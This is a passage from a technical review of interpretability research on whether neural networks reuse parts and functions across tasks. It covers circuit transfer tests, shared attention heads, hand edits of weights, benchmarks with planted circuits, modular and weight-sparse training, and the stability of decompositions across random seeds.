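A network can reuse a part without reusing its function. Suppose a unit h passes on input x1 in task A and input x2 in task B. Removing h ruins both tasks, so the network reuses the part. Whether it also reuses the function depends on how we describe what h does. "Passes on the input that the task needs" is true in both tasks, but "passes on x1" is true only in task A. Someone who relied on the second description and edited h to change how the network handles x1 would also change how it handles x2.

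Counting shared parts can't distinguish these cases. Better evidence comes from checking whether one task's circuit can perform the other task, or whether the shared part responds to the same information in both.

### Circuits for ten string operations

In *Circuit Compositions*, Philipp Mondorf, Sondre Wold and Barbara Plank trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. Six operations work on one string. The other four take two strings and either join them, in one order or the other (append and prepend), or delete one of them. The operations are similar enough that the model could naturally reuse parts of one for another. For example, it could repeat a string by copying it twice.

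Like Csordás and colleagues, the researchers found a circuit for each operation by learning a mask, but they masked activations instead of weights. They replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over examples of the same operation. Each activation's mask is σ(β·s), and training adjusts s so that the circuit matches the intact model's output with as few activations as possible. The masks can be fractional at first, but β increases after each round of training, which pushes them towards 0 or 1.

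The table shows how accurately each circuit performs all six single-string operations when it runs alone.

| Circuit for | Output for A B C D | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| Echo | A B C D D | 83% | 93% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Reverse | D C B A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
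| Swap | D B C A | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Shift | B C D A | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The circuits for echo, repeat and swap can all copy, but the copy circuit can't perform those three operations. This makes sense if each of them consists of copying plus something else. Some of the other transfer may occur only because the tasks overlap. Swap and reverse give the same output for strings of two or three symbols, which could explain much of the swap circuit's 27% on reversal.

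Overlap with the copy circuit is a poor predictor of whether another circuit can copy. The repeat circuit contains 42% of the copy circuit and copies with 90% accuracy, while the reverse circuit contains 57% of it and can't copy at all. Random circuits of the same sizes would contain only 20% and 16% of the copy circuit, respectively, so the model does reuse activations across operations.

The two-string operations show the same mismatch. The append and prepend circuits overlap more than any other pair, and 46% of the activations found in either circuit are in both. The prepend circuit scores 64% on append, but the append circuit scores 0% on prepend. This may be partly because the prepend circuit is the largest of the ten, with 39% of all activations.

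Transfer scores also depend on which output positions are counted. The researchers measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the intact model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On swapping, the copy circuit scored 0.64 averaged over the whole output, but 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols, because it kept copying.

### Joining two circuits

Mondorf and colleagues then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. They set all other activations to their average values for the first circuit's operation.

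| Joined circuits | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, then reverse | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Swap, then reverse | 57% | 2% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 33% |

Both combinations gain an ability. The first scores 78% on echo, while its two circuits score 6% and 0% alone. The second scores 33% on shift, while its circuits score 7% and 0% alone. The researchers see this as a sign of some modularity.

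However, joining the reverse circuit to the repeat circuit reduced accuracy on reversal from 96% to 10%. A self-contained module for reversing strings should keep working when researchers switch on other activations. The procedure may have caused part of the loss, because the reverse circuit had to run with averages from the repeat examples instead of its own. Even so, a component that depends so heavily on the activations around it is not easy to reuse.

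The gains are also hard to interpret. The intact model can perform every operation, including echo, so adding almost any activations to a circuit brings it closer to that model. A useful control would add the same number of random activations to the repeat circuit. Copying a string and then starting to reverse it produces the last symbol twice, which could explain the echo result, but only after the fact. There is no equally simple explanation for why swap and reverse should produce shift.

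The model also learned commands that apply one operation to the result of another during training, and these would make a fairer test of recombination. If the circuits for swap and reverse are modules, joining them should let the model swap a string's ends and then reverse it. Researchers would know the right output before running the test.

### A vocabulary of reusable units

He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to build a stock of small circuits that many tasks share. A researcher who recognised one of them in a new task could reuse its description instead of studying it again. They worked with an 8-billion-parameter medical language model, using four tasks to build the units and four others to test them. The method has five steps:

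1. Turn every task into multiple-choice questions, so that each answer is a single token.
2. Find a circuit for each task with EAP-IG, keeping the ten highest-scoring parts in every layer.
3. Compare the circuits in pairs and keep the sections that two circuits have in common.
4. Divide these sections into connected units. A trained network moves parts between units to make each unit more compact and to increase the information that neighbouring units share.
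5. Ask a more capable language model to describe each unit from the words to which it responds most strongly.

Three of the measures matter most here. *Reusability* is the share of tasks whose circuit contains the whole unit. *Consistency* is the largest share of tasks for which the descriptions of a unit agree. *Composability* is how much the output of one unit reveals about the output of the next. The table shows He and colleagues' results, averaged over the four test tasks.

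| Units | Reusability | Consistency | Composability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the full method | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Random, from sections that circuits share | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Random, from whole circuits | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

The method found parts that recur more often than random parts, but their function was no more consistent. The scores also overstate consistency, because a unit with a different description for every task still counts as matching itself on one task. With four tasks, it would score 0.25.

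Reusability also has a weakness as a measure, because it can rise simply when circuits contain more units. When the researchers increased the number of parts they kept per layer from 5 to 15, reusability rose from about 0.20 to 0.40. The model had not changed, so the increase is not evidence that it reuses its parts more.

Results on GPT-2 Small look better. Using units built from four other language tasks, the method recovered 23 of the 25 known parts of the indirect-object circuit and 7 of the 8 in a circuit that forms three-letter acronyms. These figures don't account for any extra parts the units include, so selecting the whole network would give a perfect score.

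Head 9 in layer 9 belongs to both circuits. It copies a name in one task and a capital letter in the other, so "copies what it attends to" describes it well in both. The generated descriptions are much vaguer. One unit includes heads that copy names and a head that helps exclude a repeated name, and its description is "extracting and assessing contextual relevance". Almost any attention head could fit that description, so finding that it still applies in a new task would be weak evidence of a shared function.

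In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) look for recurring groups of sparse features instead. They divide each circuit into groups by comparing the contexts in which each feature is most active. They then look for features that often fall in the same group across circuits for similar tasks, and call these "modular feature groups". In circuits that continue numbered sequences, one group detects an opening bracket and another continues a pattern from earlier in the text.

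The evidence for these groups consists of examples. The method relies on what activates the features, so it measures upstream similarity. Lange and colleagues found that upstream similarity is a poor guide to what units do for the rest of a network. Lesioning a whole group in several tasks would test whether its features also share a function.

Cao and colleagues also tested their comparison method on features for adding two digits, following work by Lindsey and colleagues in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Gemma 2 2B all 100 sums of two digits and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. A feature for "the first number is 5" is active in a single row of the resulting grid. Volunteers generally preferred the matches found by Cao and colleagues' method, without knowing which method had produced each match. A grid like this, unlike a label such as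 "maths", describes a feature precisely enough for researchers to check whether it does the same job elsewhere.

### A shared core for copying from context

Attention heads that copy irrelevant words provide better evidence of a shared function. If a text reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a language model becomes more likely to continue with "Tokyo", even though the correct answer is Beijing. Niu and colleagues named this effect *contextual entrainment* in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) and argued that the heads responsible for it are largely specific to a task or relation.

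Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this claim with 19 relations, such as countries and their capitals or objects and their colours. They sorted the relations into four families. For each relation, they trained a mask to find 80 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal best counteracts the distraction. Their measure uses the right answer's lead over the distracting word in raw score:

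recovery = (lead after removal − lead before removal) / (lead lost to the distraction)

If the distracting sentence cuts the lead from 4 to 1 and removing the heads raises it to 2.5, recovery is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The table gives averages over the 19 relations.

| Heads removed | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Found on the tested relation alone | 1.40 |
| Found on the relation's family | 1.31 |
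| Found on the family, excluding the heads from the mixture | 0.96 |
| Rarely found in searches on single relations | 0.08 |

A set of heads chosen using a mixture of all relations works about as well as a set chosen for the tested relation. This alone would not prove that the relations share anything, because Rai and colleagues showed that a circuit from mixed data can combine several mechanisms. But the sets chosen for single relations shared an average of 33 heads with the set from the mixture, compared with about 6 by chance.

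Zheng and Shi also point out that 75 of the 80 heads from the mixture appeared in at least one of the single-relation sets. This is weaker evidence, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of the 80.

A set of heads still worked best on the relation where the researchers found it, with recovery 0.51 above the average for all sets tested on that relation. Its recovery was only 0.07 above average on other relations in the same family, and 0.05 below average on other families. Family sets that excluded the shared core's heads still achieved a recovery of 0.96, so the shared core is not necessary for high recovery.

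A recovery above 1 means that removing the heads gave the right answer a bigger lead than it had before the distraction. The search favors larger effects without limit, a problem Tanyel and Ayvaz found in searches for subspaces, so removing these heads may do more than undo the copying. But on questions without a distraction, removing the shared set barely changed performance, while removing sets found on single relations typically did more harm. The shared set therefore seems more specific to copying than to recalling facts.

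The effects of removing the heads also roughly add up. The researchers removed three non-overlapping sets separately and together: a shared core, heads for the family, and heads for the relation. The estimated increases in the lead were 2.94 for the core, 1.01 for the family heads and 1.16 for the relation heads. Adding the separate effects explains 57.2% of the variation in results, and allowing the sets to interact raises this to only 57.8%. The rest of the variation must have other causes, such as differences between relations.

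This result is more orderly than the one Mondorf and colleagues got by combining circuits, but the test was also easier. All three sets were selected for the same effect, and removing parts that each contribute to one effect requires less coordination than combining parts to do something new.

### The same heads, different facts

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied attention heads shared across tasks in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), Mohapatra and Bassett cite that work for the finding that different tasks can reuse heads and substantial parts of the same circuit. Mohapatra and Bassett ask what the shared heads do in each task.

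Their prompts state whether each of three connections is present: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One instruction asks about the first fact and another about the second, while the facts stay the same. For a given attention head, they measure

response share of fact f = E_f / (E_1 + E_2 + E_3)

where E_f is the average squared change in the head's output when fact f changes from absent to present.

To switch tasks without changing the prompt, they add a vector to the model's activations in an early layer. The vector is the average activation under the instruction to read fact 2 minus the average under the instruction to read fact 1. In both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-14B, this edit changed the answer on all 512 prompts where the two instructions require different answers and on none of the 512 where they require the same one. Random edits changed no answers.

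After the switch, the share of the response that depended on fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points for two selected heads in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 points for two in Qwen, even though the written instruction still specified fact 1. A researcher who had studied these heads only under the first instruction might have called them detectors of fact 1, but that description would be wrong under the second instruction.

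But the early edit changed the heads' inputs, not their weights. In the late layers, the typical head scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch from one fact to the other. Such a widespread change suggests that the early edit determines which fact the later layers receive. A head that always passes on "the fact that the question asks about" would behave this way too, so the results rule out only the narrower description.

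It is also unclear how much these two heads matter. Restoring one head's original output after the edit reversed only 0.6–1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. Either many heads carry the same information or the answer depends mostly on other parts of the network.

Mohapatra and Bassett found a second kind of dependence that is harder to explain by changing the description. They fine-tuned both models on similar tasks and asked them whether two connections were both present. They then added the same change to an earlier head's output in two situations, one where the fact it represents could affect the answer and one where it could not because the second connection was absent. When the fact could affect the answer, the average squared response of a later head was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. The effect of a component's output therefore depends on the state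 of the rest of the network.

This dependence limits prediction more in Gemma than in Qwen. The researchers estimated how the later head responds to the earlier one before and after the task switch, this time without fine-tuning, and used each estimate to predict the effect of changing a fact. Compared with using the average of the two estimates, using the one for the current task reduced the average squared error by 53.6% in Gemma. The reduction in Qwen was only 5.0%, so a single estimate would have worked almost as well for both tasks there.

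These results are compatible with Zheng and Shi's shared core, because the information a head carries can change while its operation stays the same. For example, a head that copies an earlier answer will carry "Tokyo" in one text and "hospital" in another.

### Editing one piece of the weights by hand

If researchers know what a component does, they should be able to repurpose it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with one component from their decomposition of a small language model. They had trained the decomposition with the random and adversarial masks described earlier. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o".

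Most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so replacing every token that follows a colon would not work. The researchers found six pieces in the third layer's MLP block that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to anything else, including the same character in other contexts. They edited one of the six.

For an input x, a rank-one piece adds U·(V·x) to the block's output, where V is its *read direction*, U is its *write direction* and V·x is a single number. The edit keeps V and replaces U:

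new contribution = −α·û·(V·x)

Here û is the direction that makes "o" more likely as the next token, and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because V·x is negative when this piece responds to an emoticon. With α = 3, for example, an emoticon with V·x = −2 adds 6 units in the direction of "o", while an ordinary colon with V·x = 0 adds nothing.

The edit made the model predict "o" after the start of an emoticon, as intended. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the model's predictions before and after the edit for the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, and for tokens across the whole dataset where the piece was unimportant.

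They also compared the edit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They trained additions to the same matrix to predict "o" in the right places and leave other predictions unchanged.

| Method | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 training examples | Better than the hand edit | Not better than the hand edit |
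| LoRA, 947 training examples | Better than the hand edit | Better than the hand edit |

The hand edit was therefore competitive only when there was little training data. Bushnaq and colleagues call the result very preliminary and the example "cherry picked", because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have a few dedicated pieces in the model. They also used the first editing method they tried. One more layer processes the edited block's output before the final prediction, and they suggest that choosing a direction that affects that layer less could reduce the side effects.

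The edit is good evidence that the piece's read direction is specific to emoticons. If that direction also responded strongly to ordinary colons, the edited model would predict "o" after them. The edit is much weaker evidence about what the piece originally did, because it discarded the original write direction. A direction that only detects emoticons could have worked just as well, even if the original model made little use of it.

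The edit also does not show that the piece handles emoticons by itself. Five similar pieces remained in place, and a strong enough push towards "o" could overpower whatever they contribute. Researchers could test whether the original piece is necessary by removing it and checking which emoticons the model can still complete. To test recombination, they could edit two pieces with unrelated jobs, first separately and then together, and check whether the side effects of the joint edit exceed those of the separate edits.

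## Experiments with known or deliberately built modules

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of GPT-2 or Llama, so when a lesion and an isolation test give conflicting results about a component, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Researchers can settle this only in networks whose mechanisms they already know, usually because they built them in.

Suppose a designer knows that exactly 10 of a network's 100 connections perform a task, and a search method selects 12 connections, including 9 of those 10. The method has missed 10% of the true connections and wrongly included 3 of the other 90, or about 3%. No one could calculate these error rates for an ordinary network, because no one knows exactly which of its connections perform the task.

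### Recovering the parts of a toy model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD, their method for splitting weights into rank-one pieces, on a small model that copies its input through a bottleneck:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x lists the strengths of several features, most of which are zero at any one time. W compresses them into fewer numbers, Wᵀ expands them again, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With five features and two dimensions, W has five columns, which point toward the corners of a regular pentagon. When only one feature is present, removing the other four features' columns should make almost no difference. The right decomposition of W therefore has five pieces, one per column.

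SPD had 20 pieces available. Five of them each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. To measure the match, the researchers used the *mean max cosine similarity*:

MMCS = average over features j of [the highest cosine, over all pieces, between column j of the piece and column j of W]

The cosine is 1 if two columns point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The MMCS was 1.000 for both this model and a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The lengths matched too, with average ratios of 0.993 and 1.010. APD, the predecessor of SPD, gave ratios of about 0.9, so its pieces were roughly 10% too short.

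The researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of the model. The matrix is two-dimensional, so it needs two rank-one pieces. SPD used exactly two, although more were available, which is evidence that it doesn't keep splitting one operation into unnecessarily fine parts. APD failed on this model.

A decomposition can merge two mechanisms and still get a perfect MMCS of 1. For example, if two features share a single dimension and W is the row (1, −1), then W is itself a rank-one matrix. A decomposition that kept W as one component would score 1, because that component's columns match both columns of W exactly. This can't happen in the pentagon, where no two columns lie on the same line.

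Even in a toy model, the right answer isn't always known. Another of the models computes y = x + ReLU(x) for 100 features with only 50 neurons. SPD split the model's input weights into 100 pieces, one per feature, as the researchers expected. It split the output weights into 50 pieces that are all needed together and so amount to one large component, whereas APD had found about 100 separate components. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD was run with a badly chosen setting. But they had considered both answers possible beforehand, so this comparison doesn't test the methods against a known answer.

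### Several mechanisms in one piece

Merging is a more general problem for rank-one pieces. In their work on VPD, the successor to SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits form groups of eight that share the same source neurons or the same target neurons. If eight circuits write along the same direction u but read from different directions v₁ to v₈, their weights add up to

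u·v₁ᵀ + … + u·v₈ᵀ = u·(v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ

The right-hand side is a single rank-one piece. It is important whenever any of the eight circuits is active, and the pieces for the other groups can be on or off in any combination. Each input still needs one piece, the same number as if each circuit had its own. The merged decomposition therefore passes the strict test of the previous sections, and the penalty on total importance does not push training to separate the circuits.

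But the merged piece does eight jobs, so lesioning it would damage all eight, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they depend on a common mechanism. VPD's extra penalty for pieces that are important on many inputs favours splitting such pieces up, although Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best way to make pieces simple.

### Transformers with planted circuits

Toy models of this kind have no attention heads. For transformers, researchers can use Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, so they know which head or MLP block carries out each step.

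However, most of the weights and activations in Tracr's transformers are zero, and no features are in superposition, so a search method could do well on them and fail on a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to contain known circuits for *InterpBench* (2024). Of these, 85 carry out Tracr programs and one has a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

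Gupta and colleagues replace one step's value in the program, and the matching part's activation in the new transformer, with those from another input. They train the transformer to give the same output as the program after this swap. This alone doesn't stop parts outside the planned circuit from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. One part of the transformer could output 3x + 2, as planned, while two others add 4x and −4x. Swapping the planned part would still give the right output, because the other two cancel out. To prevent this, they also swap parts outside the planned circuit and penalise any change in the output.

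The researchers checked 16 of the finished transformers by replacing one part at a time. The table shows the largest share of answers that changed in each of four of these transformers when they replaced a part outside the circuit.

| Transformer | Value from another input | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | 9% | 9% | 43% |
| Model 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Model 8 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
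| Model 11 | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Under the two milder replacements, the parts outside the circuit hardly matter. Zeroing them can make them look essential, probably because training allows them to supply a constant value that the rest of the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Either way, a lesion test with zeros would produce many false alarms in Model 4.

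Lesions can miss true parts as well. In Model 8, swapping the value of at least one part of the planted circuit never changed the answer. Isolation tests can also reject the true circuit. Removing everything outside it sharply reduced accuracy in some of the transformers, mainly those that output a number instead of a category. In Model 3, only 29% of outputs stayed within 0.1 of the original, but 84% stayed within 0.25, so whether the true circuit passes as sufficient depends on how much error the test allows.

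### How well search methods find the planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on the 16 transformers. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output and cuts each connection whose removal makes little difference. Two versions of subnetwork probing each train a mask, one over parts and the other over connections. The last two methods are attribution patching with and without integrated gradients.

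Gupta and colleagues compared the methods by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a random true connection above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. They used this measure because every method has a setting that determines how much of the network it keeps, so comparing error counts at a single setting would be unfair.

ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) did not differ significantly, and ACDC did significantly better than every other method. Subnetwork probing over connections was a close third, and ordinary attribution patching did poorly. Compared with subnetwork probing over parts, ACDC had an effect size of 0.742, meaning that ACDC's score on one randomly chosen transformer would be higher than the other method's score on another about 74% of the time. No method was best on every transformer,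 and on one of them three other methods beat ACDC.

An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, did not show a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Hand-found circuits are a poor standard for scoring these methods because they can leave out important parts. In GPT-2 Small, for example, some parts outside the published indirect-object circuit have larger effects than some parts inside it. Swapping the first MLP block's activation changes the answer in 99.9% of cases, but the published circuit contains only attention heads, so a method that correctly identified this block would be scored lower for including it.

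The strong result for EAP-IG is reassuring, because Li and Subramani, Kisako and colleagues, and Rai and colleagues all used it to find circuits. Ordinary attribution patching may not deserve its low rank. The method relies on derivatives, and Gupta and colleagues found very small derivatives in their transformers, possibly because they trained the models until the planted circuits were perfect. They call the benchmark a worst case, meaning that a method that fails on such small models will not succeed on large ones. This doesn't follow if a method fails because of how they planted the circuits.

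The benchmark also can't measure specificity, since each transformer runs only one algorithm. It can show that a method finds the parts for a task, but not that the method separates them from the parts for another task.

Researchers can also use planted circuits to check explanations of what components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components to 84 such circuits. An AI agent receives a circuit and has to work out the role of each component. Researchers can then compare its answer with the role the original program gave that component.

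### Interpretable features in untrained transformers

A transformer with random weights can serve as a negative control. It has learned nothing, so any learned module that a method reports in it is a false positive. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features even in random networks, and that automated interpretability scores don't distinguish these networks from trained ones.

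One likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network enters different states for different words, and the residual stream carries each token's starting values through every layer. A feature that responds only to the word "the" would be easy to describe accurately in any network that keeps words distinct, but the description would reflect the text more than anything the network had learned.

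This undermines clear labels as evidence for modules. The neuron groups of Yu and colleagues, the gene-activity groups of Kendiukhov and the feature groups of Cao and colleagues all have sensible labels, but none of the three studies removed a whole group to see what it does. Without a matching analysis of an untrained network, it is hard to know how many of the labels reflect learning.

The finding has little bearing on lesion tests of behaviour. A random transformer can't add, so removing its features can't damage its addition. Li and Subramani, by contrast, removed sparse features from a trained model and damaged some tasks more than others. The finding also doesn't show that the features of trained networks are meaningless, because two sets of features can get equally good scores for different reasons. Searches that optimise a component for a task do need a random-network control, as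 Lepori and colleagues showed by running a mask search on random networks.

### Giving neurons a position

Researchers can also train a network to have modules and then check whether the tests detect them. *Brain-inspired modular training*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), takes its idea from the brain, where long connections are costly. It has three ingredients:

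1. Every neuron gets a position in space, for example on a flat sheet.
2. The training loss includes a charge for each connection, which is higher for longer connections.
3. From time to time, the method swaps the positions of neurons in a layer if this shortens their connections.

Swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes, but it can move neurons that work together next to each other, which small adjustments to the weights could not do. In the resulting networks, the modules are visible in a simple drawing of the connections.

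*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether this training method helps with finding circuits. It compared five versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits: one with no penalty, one with a plain penalty on all weights, one that also penalises connection length, one that also swaps neurons, and one with everything combined. This design can separate the effect of having few connections from that of having short ones.

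One of the target circuits was for detecting closed loops. Nainani gave the network an image of a 3, replaced its activations one neuron at a time with those for an 8, and kept the neurons that brought the output closest to the output for an 8. He did the same with 5 and 6. He reports that the full method found better, sparser circuits faster than the alternatives did.

The procedure keeps a fixed number of neurons in every layer, so it returns a "loop circuit" whether or not the network has one. An 8 has extra ink at the lower left compared with a 3, as does a 6 compared with a 5. Neurons that only detect this ink would pass the test on both pairs. The experiment supports the claim that modular training makes circuits easier to find, but the "loop circuits" may not detect loops.

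### Rewarding separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, reward modularity directly. They divide a layer's input and output neurons into k matching clusters and measure

C = (sum of squared weights inside the clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

For the output weights of the two-unit network with the extra connection, C is (2² + 3²)/(2² + 3² + 0.1²), or about 0.999. With k equal clusters and no structure, C would be about 1/k. Because the weights are squared, small ones add very little to C, although they can still affect the output when the inputs are large.

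The researchers first used spectral clustering to look for clusters in networks with ordinary training, based on either the weights or which weights tend to change together during training. In a classifier for small colour photographs, the best division into two clusters had a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance, and C fell as the number of clusters rose. The researchers describe the clusters as highly enmeshed and report similar results for a small language model, Pythia-70M. This agrees with Filan and colleagues' findings.

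Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to minimise

task loss − λ·C

where λ sets the importance of modularity. They didn't search for natural clusters first. Clusters from the algorithm gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they simply cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, with every weight matrix completely divided into blocks.

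Each cluster in the photograph classifier went through two tests. The first set all the other clusters to zero to see what the cluster could do alone. The second set only that cluster to zero. Some clusters specialised in particular classes. One could recognise deer almost perfectly by itself, and without it the network could hardly recognise them at all. Another was sufficient for ships and a third for trucks. The intact network was more than 95% accurate on every class, so the division into clusters did not make it perform poorly.

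Hod and colleagues, by contrast, removed clusters from ordinary image classifiers and found no specialisation in classes. Since removal can reveal such specialisation when it exists, their negative result probably isn't just due to an insensitive test, although they used different networks and chose clusters differently.

The evidence from a language model is weaker. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text with four clusters and a reward for modularity. Most predictions needed only one or two clusters, while a large share needed three or four in a copy fine-tuned the same way without the reward. A cluster that is sufficient by itself may be a specialist, or it may be one of several that can each make the same prediction. Counting clusters can't distinguish these cases, but removing each cluster and checking which kinds of text the model predicts less well would.

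### Transformers with very few connections

The most detailed results on built-in modules come from OpenAI. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many of them.

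They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of neurons and channels that still performs it, replacing each of the others with its average value over the whole training distribution. This set, the circuit, had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

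These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from a dense model (one without the restriction on weights) that predicted code equally well. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed a circuit and left everything else in place, so the circuits were also necessary.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
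2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
3. The copied signal makes the matching mark the more likely next token.

Even this circuit is connected to the rest of the model. Its four main parts have 41 connections, of which the task uses 9. In another circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, the six channels involved have 283 connections. Some nodes also respond to things outside the task. The circuits are compact but at best nearly decomposable.

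Gao and colleagues used the nesting circuit to predict errors in the full model. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and the model would no longer detect that it was inside a nested list. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list would cause errors. Both predictions were correct. Like the duplicate-name test of Wang and colleagues, these predictions are good evidence because they don't depend on any choice of ablation.

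The isolation tests have some weaknesses. After finding each circuit, the researchers adjusted the scale and offset of its output scores, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified. The masks also remove everything outside the circuit at once, and VPD's six-piece circuit for "her" looked more complete than it was under that same condition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that only a test like causal scrubbing could give full confidence in their circuits.

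These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Removing more weights while keeping the total number of parameters fixed makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

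### From built modules to ordinary networks

These experiments show that a network can do some tasks with well-separated parts, but not that training produces such parts when nothing rewards them. The blocks that Golechha and colleagues imposed were arbitrary, and a different division would presumably have led to different modules.

Direct comparisons mostly suggest that ordinary networks are less modular. Their clusters are enmeshed and their circuits are larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a similar contrast for single weights. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers had their own explanation, far more than in dense models, including a dense counterpart to one of the sparse models.

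However, all of these measures count neurons, channels or single weights, so they would miss modules that lie along other directions. In the original two-unit network, the path from x1 to y1 has two connections. After the rotation, x1 reaches y1 through both hidden units, so the path has four connections, but the two outputs are just as separable as before. Some of the sixteenfold difference in circuit size could arise this way, because sparse training may align modules with neurons as well as separate them.

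Gao and colleagues also have some evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. Long lists also confused dense models of similar ability, as we would expect if they too averaged over brackets. In a more direct test, the researchers trained a sparse model to match the computations of an already trained dense model. They also trained *bridges*, maps that translate activations between the two models at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

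The edits show that the dense model responds to these directions in the expected way, but a direction that controls one answer can also affect many others. To test for this, researchers could remove the translated direction from the dense model and measure how much performance drops on the quotation-mark task and on the other 19 tasks. If performance dropped only on the quotation-mark task, the dense model would have a part specific to that task that counting its connections had not revealed.

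## Whether different runs and methods find the same components

Researchers can decompose an ordinary network twice and compare the results, even though there is no known correct decomposition to check them against. The components may change with the random seed (which sets a training run's random starting values), the number of components allowed, or the method. If they do, the boundaries between them may reflect the procedure rather than the network.

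Agreement between runs is not enough, because a bias that all runs share will repeat too. A rule that always put a layer's first hundred neurons in one group would give the same groups every time, whatever the network did. Shared biases can be hard to notice. An earlier study had matched sparse autoencoder features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that the developers of those autoencoders had started them all from the same seed, which probably helped the features match.

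### The same autoencoder with another seed

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each feature has a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize total similarity, first using the read directions and then using the write directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

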